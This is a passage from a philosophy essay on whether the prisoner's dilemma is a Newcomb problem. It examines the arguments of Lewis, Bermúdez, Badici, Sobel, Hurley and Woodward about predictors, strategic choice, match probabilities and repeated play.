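In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's choice is itself such a process, so Lewis's step from (3) to (3'') is like inferring that someone has the key from the fact that Ann has it. The prisoner doesn't need to be confident that the partner's choice agrees with a second process, because there isn't one.

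The position of "there is" matters because, if it came after "if and only if", the clause would mean that I get the million exactly when some process somewhere points to my declining. A friend's lucky guess would then be enough to fill the box. Badici rejects that reading because we can learn nothing about what is in the box from the mere existence of such a process.

He treats the player's knowledge in the same way. There has to be some process such that the player is confident that the million depends on its outcome. A prisoner who knows the payoffs is confident that the million depends on his partner's choice, even if he has never heard of Lewis or thought of his partner as a simulation.

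A referee for Badici's article objected that decision problems differ according to what the player knows, so a prisoner in a Newcomb problem must know that his partner's choice predicts his own. Badici replies that it is enough for prisoners to know they are both rational and in symmetrical circumstances, and that they do know this. But many don't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a prisoner needs to know only his own payoffs to see that defecting dominates. He might think his partner is a fool, or have no opinion about him. And if he knows they are both rational and thinks rational people follow dominance, he may expect his partner to defect no matter what he does, like Sobel's prisoner with the file.

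So the referee is right about Newcomb problems in the demanding sense, where the two theories must disagree. They disagree only if the player thinks his own choice is evidence about his partner's. But he doesn't have to think the evidence is strong, and Bermúdez's argument requires him to be highly confident that their choices will match.

Bermúdez's argument also has a gap between its two parts. The bridge δ ↔ γ connects my partner's choice with a prediction about me, but to rule out the mismatched outcomes, I would have to be confident that my partner's choice agrees with mine. The bridge supports that confidence only if the prediction is almost sure to be right. As Badici notes, the million depends on what the prediction is, not on whether it comes true.

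Suppose a predictor is right only 51% of the time, whichever option people choose. I can be certain that the opaque box contains a million if and only if he predicted that I would decline, and still think that his prediction is little better than a coin toss. The evidential expected value is then $510,000 for declining and $491,000 for taking, so evidential and causal decision theory disagree. I satisfy Bermúdez's condition for a Newcomb problem, C*p*(α ↔ γ), but I think all four outcomes are quite possible.

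Bermúdez could reply that a process which is right 51% of the time doesn't "warrant" a prediction. That would be a fair point in everyday speech, since few people would trust a weather forecaster with that record. But Lewis explicitly accepts poor replicas, and his threshold of 0.5005 would make no sense if he required good ones. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013), published the same year as Bermúdez's article, also argues that Bermúdez's counterargument is unsound and that Lewis's position is correct.

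### How likely a mismatch can be

Lewis's claim can survive Bermúdez's objection if there is a game in which the theories disagree and the players still take all four outcomes seriously. Such games are easy to construct. Let the prisoner be 60% confident of a match whichever option he chooses, and let him be undecided, so that he thinks himself equally likely to take or decline. He then assigns these probabilities:

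| | Partner declines | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | 30% | 20% |
| **Take** | 20% | 30% |

The mismatched outcomes have a combined probability of 40%. With Lewis's prizes, evidential theorists still tell the prisoner to decline the thousand, and causal theorists still tell him to take it. This case meets everyone's standard for a prisoner's dilemma and is a Newcomb problem in the demanding sense. Neal notes that Arif Ahmed, after rejecting an objection similar to the tickle defense, also concluded in 2014 that prisoner's dilemmas can produce a real conflict between the theories.

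How much room is left for a mismatch depends on the payoffs. If the player is equally confident of a match whichever option he chooses, the theories disagree only when the probability of a mismatch is below one minus the reliability threshold given earlier for those payoffs:

| Payoffs | Mismatch must be less likely than |
|---|---|
| Lewis's prizes | 49.95% |
| Badici's prison terms | 44.4% |
| Collins's prison terms | 28.6% |
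| Badici's boxes | 4.5% |

With Collins's prison terms, a prisoner can think there is a one in four chance that the two choices will differ and still face a conflict between the theories. With Badici's boxes, he must think the chance is less than about one in 22. Even that is far from impossible, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. This limit gets close to zero only if the gain from cooperating together rather than defecting together is tiny compared with the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In those games, Bermúdez is right that the theories disagree only when the player is nearly certain of a match.

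### Improbable outcomes and available outcomes

Suppose the reliability is 0.999. The two mismatched outcomes then have a combined probability of 0.1%, so the player is the kind Bermúdez has in mind. The evidential expected value is $999,000 for declining and $2,000 for taking. But the mismatched outcomes are just as improbable in a standard Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time.

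In an even more extreme case from Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has never been wrong. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a first mistake next time is about one in twenty thousand. Leslie observes that the grounds for opening both boxes could still seem as strong as ever.

This comparison doesn't refute Bermúdez by itself. He can accept that the mismatched outcomes become very improbable in both problems and say that only the prisoner's dilemma needs them. But then he has to explain why the dilemma needs them to be probable.

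The usual definition of a prisoner's dilemma ranks the four payoffs and doesn't involve probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players in standard treatments are rational and know this about each other. Two such players will both defect, and because both can work this out in advance, they give the other three outcomes practically no chance. If a prisoner's dilemma required players to take all four outcomes seriously, the textbook case wouldn't qualify.

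Bermúdez might answer that these players rule out outcomes only after thinking the game through, and that they had to take all four outcomes seriously while doing so. A player who is sure of matching rules out two of them before he starts. This version of the objection is better, but it still confuses how probable an outcome is with whether the player could bring it about.

Dominance reasoning depends on the second question. Suppose the partner has already decided. If the partner declined, the prisoner can get $1,000,000 by declining or $1,001,000 by taking. If the partner took, the prisoner can get nothing by declining or $1,000 by taking. Either way, he chooses between a matched outcome and a mismatched one, never between the two matched outcomes. If both mismatched outcomes were unavailable, he would have only one outcome in each case and nothing to decide.

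An option can be very unlikely and still be available. A cashier may be 99.9% sure that she won't rob the till, but she could still do it. A prisoner may likewise be 99.9% sure that his choice will match his partner's and still be free to take or decline after his partner has chosen. Some causal theorists express the difference by asking how likely it is that the partner *would* cooperate if the prisoner *were* to cooperate. When neither choice affects the other, this is the probability that the partner cooperates, and a high chance of matching doesn't change it.

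An evidential theorist will reply that an outcome with almost no probability should have almost no weight in the decision. But this is the evidential position in the dispute about Newcomb's problem. If Bermúdez uses it to decide which game the prisoners are playing, he assumes an answer to the question Lewis says both problems raise.

His objection is more persuasive when the players are exact replicas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an accomplice wired exactly like me, so that we do the same thing "of necessity". If the match is necessary, it's hard to see how a mismatched outcome could be available to either of us. Causal theorists still recommend defecting, because neither choice causes the other. But an infallible predictor raises the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, so the difficulty doesn't distinguish the two problems.

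The philosopher Mark Walker raised a related objection to Bermúdez's complaint that Lewis removes the outcomes that make the prisoner's dilemma so puzzling. Walker said Bermúdez was assuming that the dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem, and challenged him to justify this. The challenge is fair. If being nearly sure of a match made the prisoner's choice easy, being nearly sure that the prediction is right should make Newcomb's problem easy too, but philosophers still disagree about it when the predictor is almost perfect. Bermúdez replied in 2015 that the prisoner's dilemma, unlike Newcomb's problem, is a strategic choice, whose rationality depends on another person's reasoning.

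## Whether it matters that the predictor is not a player

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella is making a *parametric* choice, because the environment fixes everything except her own option. A shopkeeper setting prices against a rival is making a *strategic* choice, because the best price depends on what the rival charges, and the rival is reasoning about the shopkeeper in the same way. According to Badici, Bermúdez argued in 2015 that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice and Newcomb's problem a parametric one, so any attempt to assimilate them is "doomed from the start". Bermúdez admits that a dilemma between players who are sure they will choose alike looks like Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this is only because Lewis has turned a strategic choice into a parametric one.

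Walker answered, also in 2015, that the distinction can't justify rejecting Lewis's view. The two stories do differ in this way, so the question is whether the difference affects what either prisoner should do.

### Is the predictor playing a game?

Bermúdez argues that the predictor is not a player because it in effect knows what the agent will choose, doesn't really choose anything, and has no preferences among the outcomes.

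The point about knowledge relies on a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa, who require players to choose without knowing what the others have chosen. Badici replies that reliability isn't knowledge. A prediction has to be true to count as knowledge, and the rules of the game can't guarantee that. The prediction would also have to be justified, and epistemologists disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify it. Even an excellent record doesn't obviously disqualify the predictor. Someone who correctly guesses her opponents' throws at rock-paper-scissors nine times out of ten is still playing the game, and would be cheating only if she waited to see the other hand.

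Bermúdez also says that what the agent does directly determines what the predictor does. Badici answers that the predictor could have done otherwise and that the agent's choice doesn't cause the prediction. If it did, Lewis's clause (2) would be false, and people could get the million by declining the thousand. But Badici's claim that the predictor makes a choice is true only of some versions of the problem. In one of Lewis's versions, the predictor is a computer that sends a pulse of current to a money-putting machine, and it makes no choice. Since Lewis counts that version as a Newcomb problem too, he doesn't need the predictor to make a choice.

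Badici says that anyone playing the prediction game must prefer true predictions to false ones. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, doubts that the predictor is an egoist with a ranking of outcomes, but suggests a ranking anyway. In it, the predictor wants the agent to get something but not everything, and doesn't care whether the agent gets a million or a thousand. This is the same as Badici's ranking, because the agent gets exactly a million or exactly a thousand only when the prediction is right.

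Other writers have treated Newcomb's problem as a game. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010) sets it out as a game matrix, with the agent's choice and the prediction as the two moves.

### What a predictor would have to want

Six years after his reply to Lewis, Sobel argued in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991) that some Newcomb problems, though not all, are prisoner's dilemmas between the agent and the predictor. In these versions, it is an equilibrium for the agent to take the thousand and the predictor to predict this, because neither could do better by changing only their own move. But both would prefer the outcome in which the agent declines the thousand and the predictor foresees it.

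Whether a version fits this description depends on what the predictor wants. The table gives payoffs for four possible predictors. Filling the box counts as predicting that the agent will decline the thousand. The stingy and sponsored predictors pay the prizes with their own money. A sponsor has also promised the sponsored predictor $1,500,000 if the agent declines the thousand.

| Predictor | Agent declines, box full | Agent takes, box empty | Agent declines, box empty | Agent takes, box full |
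|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stingy | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,001,000 |
| Sponsored | $500,000 | −$1,000 | $1,500,000 | −$1,001,000 |

An accurate predictor who only wants to be right is not in a prisoner's dilemma. He does best by filling the box for people who decline the thousand and leaving it empty for people who take it, so neither filling it nor leaving it empty dominates. He also loses nothing when the agent takes the thousand, provided he predicted it.

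The stingy predictor does have a dominant option, which is to leave the box empty. But he loses every dollar the agent gains, so no outcome is better than another for both of them, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

The sponsored predictor is in a prisoner's dilemma by the usual definition. Leaving the box empty saves him a million dollars whatever the agent does. If he leaves it empty and the agent takes the thousand, he loses $1,000 and the agent gains $1,000. If he fills it and the agent declines the thousand, he gains $500,000 and the agent gains $1,000,000. The sponsor must pay more than $999,000, or the predictor wouldn't prefer the second outcome to the first. His best outcome is to leave the box empty for an agent who declines the thousand, which would make his prediction false.

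The generous predictor is a less contrived case. He wants to be right, and would rather be right about an agent who declines. He has no dominant option, but he still fits Sobel's description. He and the agent end up at an equilibrium that both like less than the outcome where the agent declines and the box is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games with this feature equilibrium dilemmas, and distinguishes them from dilemmas in which both players have a dominant option.

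A predictor with a prisoner's preferences may be no good at predicting. If the sponsored predictor follows dominance, he leaves the box empty for everyone. He is then as poor a replica as a prisoner who always defects, and both theories advise the agent to take the thousand. The accurate predictor has a motive to match the agent's choice, but a prisoner has no such motive to match his partner's. If the prisoners' choices are correlated, it is probably because the two think alike. The correlation is therefore easier to explain in Newcomb's story than in the prisoner's dilemma. This supports Sobel's view that many prisoners may see no correlation at all, but a prisoner who does see one still faces the same decision.

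### Whose decision problem it is

Lewis introduces his three clauses as "My decision problem, in a nutshell". He claims that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, not that Newcomb's predictor is a prisoner. The clauses and prizes are the same for all four predictors in the table. If the agent trusts the four predictors equally, each theory gives him the same advice in all four cases. If he cares only about his own money, the predictor's motives matter to him only as evidence about what is in the box.

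Bermúdez's definition of strategic choice suggests that the other party's reasons should matter more than this. They do in some games, such as the stag hunt. Each of two hunters chooses between hunting stag, which succeeds only if both do it, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 if he hunts stag alone, and 3 if he hunts hare, whatever the other does. He should hunt stag only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do so, and the other hunter's choice depends in the same way on what he expects the first to do.

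The prisoner's dilemma is an odd comparison here. Because defecting dominates, the causal theorist can recommend it without knowing anything about the other player's reasoning. The evidential theorist needs to know how likely the other player is to match the agent's choice, but she needs to know the same thing about Newcomb's predictor. Game theorists need both players' preferences to explain why the outcome is bad for the pair, but neither player needs to know the other's preferences to decide what to do.

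Bermúdez could reply that a player in a game isn't entitled to start with probabilities about the other player, but has to work them out from the other's reasoning, which includes reasoning about him. Suppose two prisoners know that they will both follow dominance. Each then gives his own cooperation a probability of zero. The usual formula for B, the probability that the partner cooperates given that I do, would divide by zero, so neither prisoner can do the evidential calculation.

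This is a good reason to doubt that the textbook dilemma between perfectly rational players is a Newcomb problem in the demanding sense. But the same difficulty arises for an agent who is certain that she will take the thousand from Newcomb's boxes. It comes from being certain of one's own choice, whether the other party is a person or a machine.

The answer also depends on how philosophers define Newcomb's problem. Gallow observes that the contributors to Ahmed's volume use the name inconsistently. James Joyce lists five conditions, including that each choice goes with an earlier brain state that correlates with the prediction. Huw Price and Yang Liu think the agent should regard the choice as causing the prediction, which Joyce's definition rules out. These disputes are about how the agent's choice relates to the prediction, not about what the predictor wants. Bermúdez's requirement that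 the two theories disagree doesn't rule out a predictor who is also a player either, since the theories disagree about what the prisoner who is 60% confident of a match should do.

### Cooperating as a pair

Preferences may still affect which arguments people find attractive. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, notes that evidential reasoning is much more appealing in some cases than in others, even when it applies equally well to all of them. She suggests that in the appealing cases people are actually reasoning cooperatively. Two prisoners can together bring about an outcome they would both agree to, which neither can bring about alone. Hurley thinks this collective power, and not the evidence that one choice gives about the other, makes cooperation attractive. People may find one-boxing attractive because they naturally but wrongly assume that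 they share such a power with the predictor.

This is a problem for Lewis, who says that declining the thousand in the two problems is "one opinion in two guises". If Hurley is right, many people who cooperate have a reason that one-boxers lack, even if one-boxers think they have it.

Hurley's explanation fits Nozick's example of the son who gives up academic life because it would be a sign that he has a fatal gene. The evidential argument applies to him too, but almost nobody finds it tempting, and he can't cooperate with a gene. One of Lewis's more unusual replicas provides another test, in which the other prisoner is replaced by beads on an abacus that simulate the agent equally well. The evidential theorist would give the same advice, but cooperative reasoners would have no one to cooperate with. If declining now seems much less attractive, that is evidence for Hurley.

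But her distinction doesn't separate all Newcomb problems from all prisoner's dilemmas. The generous and sponsored predictors both prefer the outcome in which the agent declines and the box is full, so the agent could reason cooperatively with either. Sobel also thinks that some versions of Newcomb's problem may allow cooperative reasoning. If Hurley's account is correct, Lewis misdescribes some of the people who cooperate, but that doesn't undermine his claim that evidential and causal theorists have the same disagreement about both problems.

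### Repeated play

Woodward's main objection is that real prisoner's dilemmas are seldom played only once. His examples include nations deciding whether to put up trade barriers, legislators deciding whether to support each other's bills, and two manufacturers setting their prices. Because the same parties meet repeatedly, Woodward thinks advice about a single Newcomb choice doesn't apply to these cases.

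Repetition matters because it can make clause (2) false. Taking my thousand today can't affect what you do today, but you may find out and take yours tomorrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, players in a repeated dilemma can use their current moves to reward or punish earlier ones, and so encourage later cooperation. I then have some influence over whether I get later millions, but not over whether I get today's.

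Suppose you always copy my previous move. With Lewis's prizes, taking the thousand today costs me a million tomorrow if we play again, so I should decline as long as the chance of another round is above one in a thousand. With the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance has to be above two-thirds. Causal theorists can accept both calculations, because both count only the effects of my choice. So a causal theorist who defects in a single dilemma can consistently cooperate in a repeated one.

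Woodward reaches a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. He says that if an agent faces Newcomb's boxes an unknown number of times, and the predictor is a little better than chance, the agent does better by always declining the $1,000 than by always taking it. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, an agent who always declines gains on average $1.9 million more over a hundred rounds.

He is right about the totals, but their significance depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor scans the agent's brain beforehand and fills all hundred boxes at once, declining the thousand has no effect on any later box, and a causal theorist will take it every time. Comparing the totals then just repeats the ordinary argument for one-boxing a hundred times. If the predictor instead learns from the agent's earlier choices, declining today can cause him to fill the box tomorrow, so the causal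 theorist also has a reason to decline.

Woodward also points out that Nozick's predictor has often predicted the same agent's choices before, so the usual Newcomb problem is the last of a series, while Lewis's prisoners choose only once. This difference affects how much the agent trusts the predictor, but it doesn't affect clause (2), because neither the last round of a series nor a single meeting has a later choice to influence.

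A repeated dilemma breaks clause (2) only if the other players notice what I did and are willing to respond. A fisherman who limits his catch in a sea with thousands of boats probably changes nobody's behavior, however many seasons he fishes. Even a visible choice may have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The second farmer can see whether the first has helped him, but his own harvest will be in by then, and he will refuse to help the first either way. The first farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

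Woodward's objection therefore limits Lewis's claim about everyday life. Many of the dilemmas Lewis calls "deplorably common" occur between people who will deal with each other again and can respond to what happened last time. They need to consider how their choices will affect what the other person does later, and Newcomb's problem excludes such effects. But the objection doesn't affect Lewis's argument about two prisoners who choose only once.

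Woodward adds that repeated Newcomb problems would still differ from repeated dilemmas, because nothing the agent does clearly benefits the predictor. The agent can't reward or punish a predictor who doesn't care what happens, but a predictor who learns from the agent's record will still respond to it, as a partner who wants cooperation will. Badici agrees that a repeated Newcomb problem is more contrived than a repeated dilemma, but he cites Roy Sorensen's 1985 argument that the two "can be solved in much the same way".

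In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) uses repetition to draw the opposite conclusion from Woodward's. He accepts Lewis's identification and applies the results of game theory to both problems. He concludes that an agent should take both boxes if she faces the choice once, but only one if she faces it indefinitely many times. He thinks this explains why both answers seem right to so many people.

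The advice for repeated play needs a condition, because repeated games also have equilibria in which both players defect forever. If the other player will take the thousand every round whatever I do, declining just costs me a thousand a round. When repeated declining does leave me richer, that can be because of its effects on later rounds, which causal theorists already accept as a reason to decline. Such cases don't support one-boxers who hold that a single choice is worth making for the evidence it gives.
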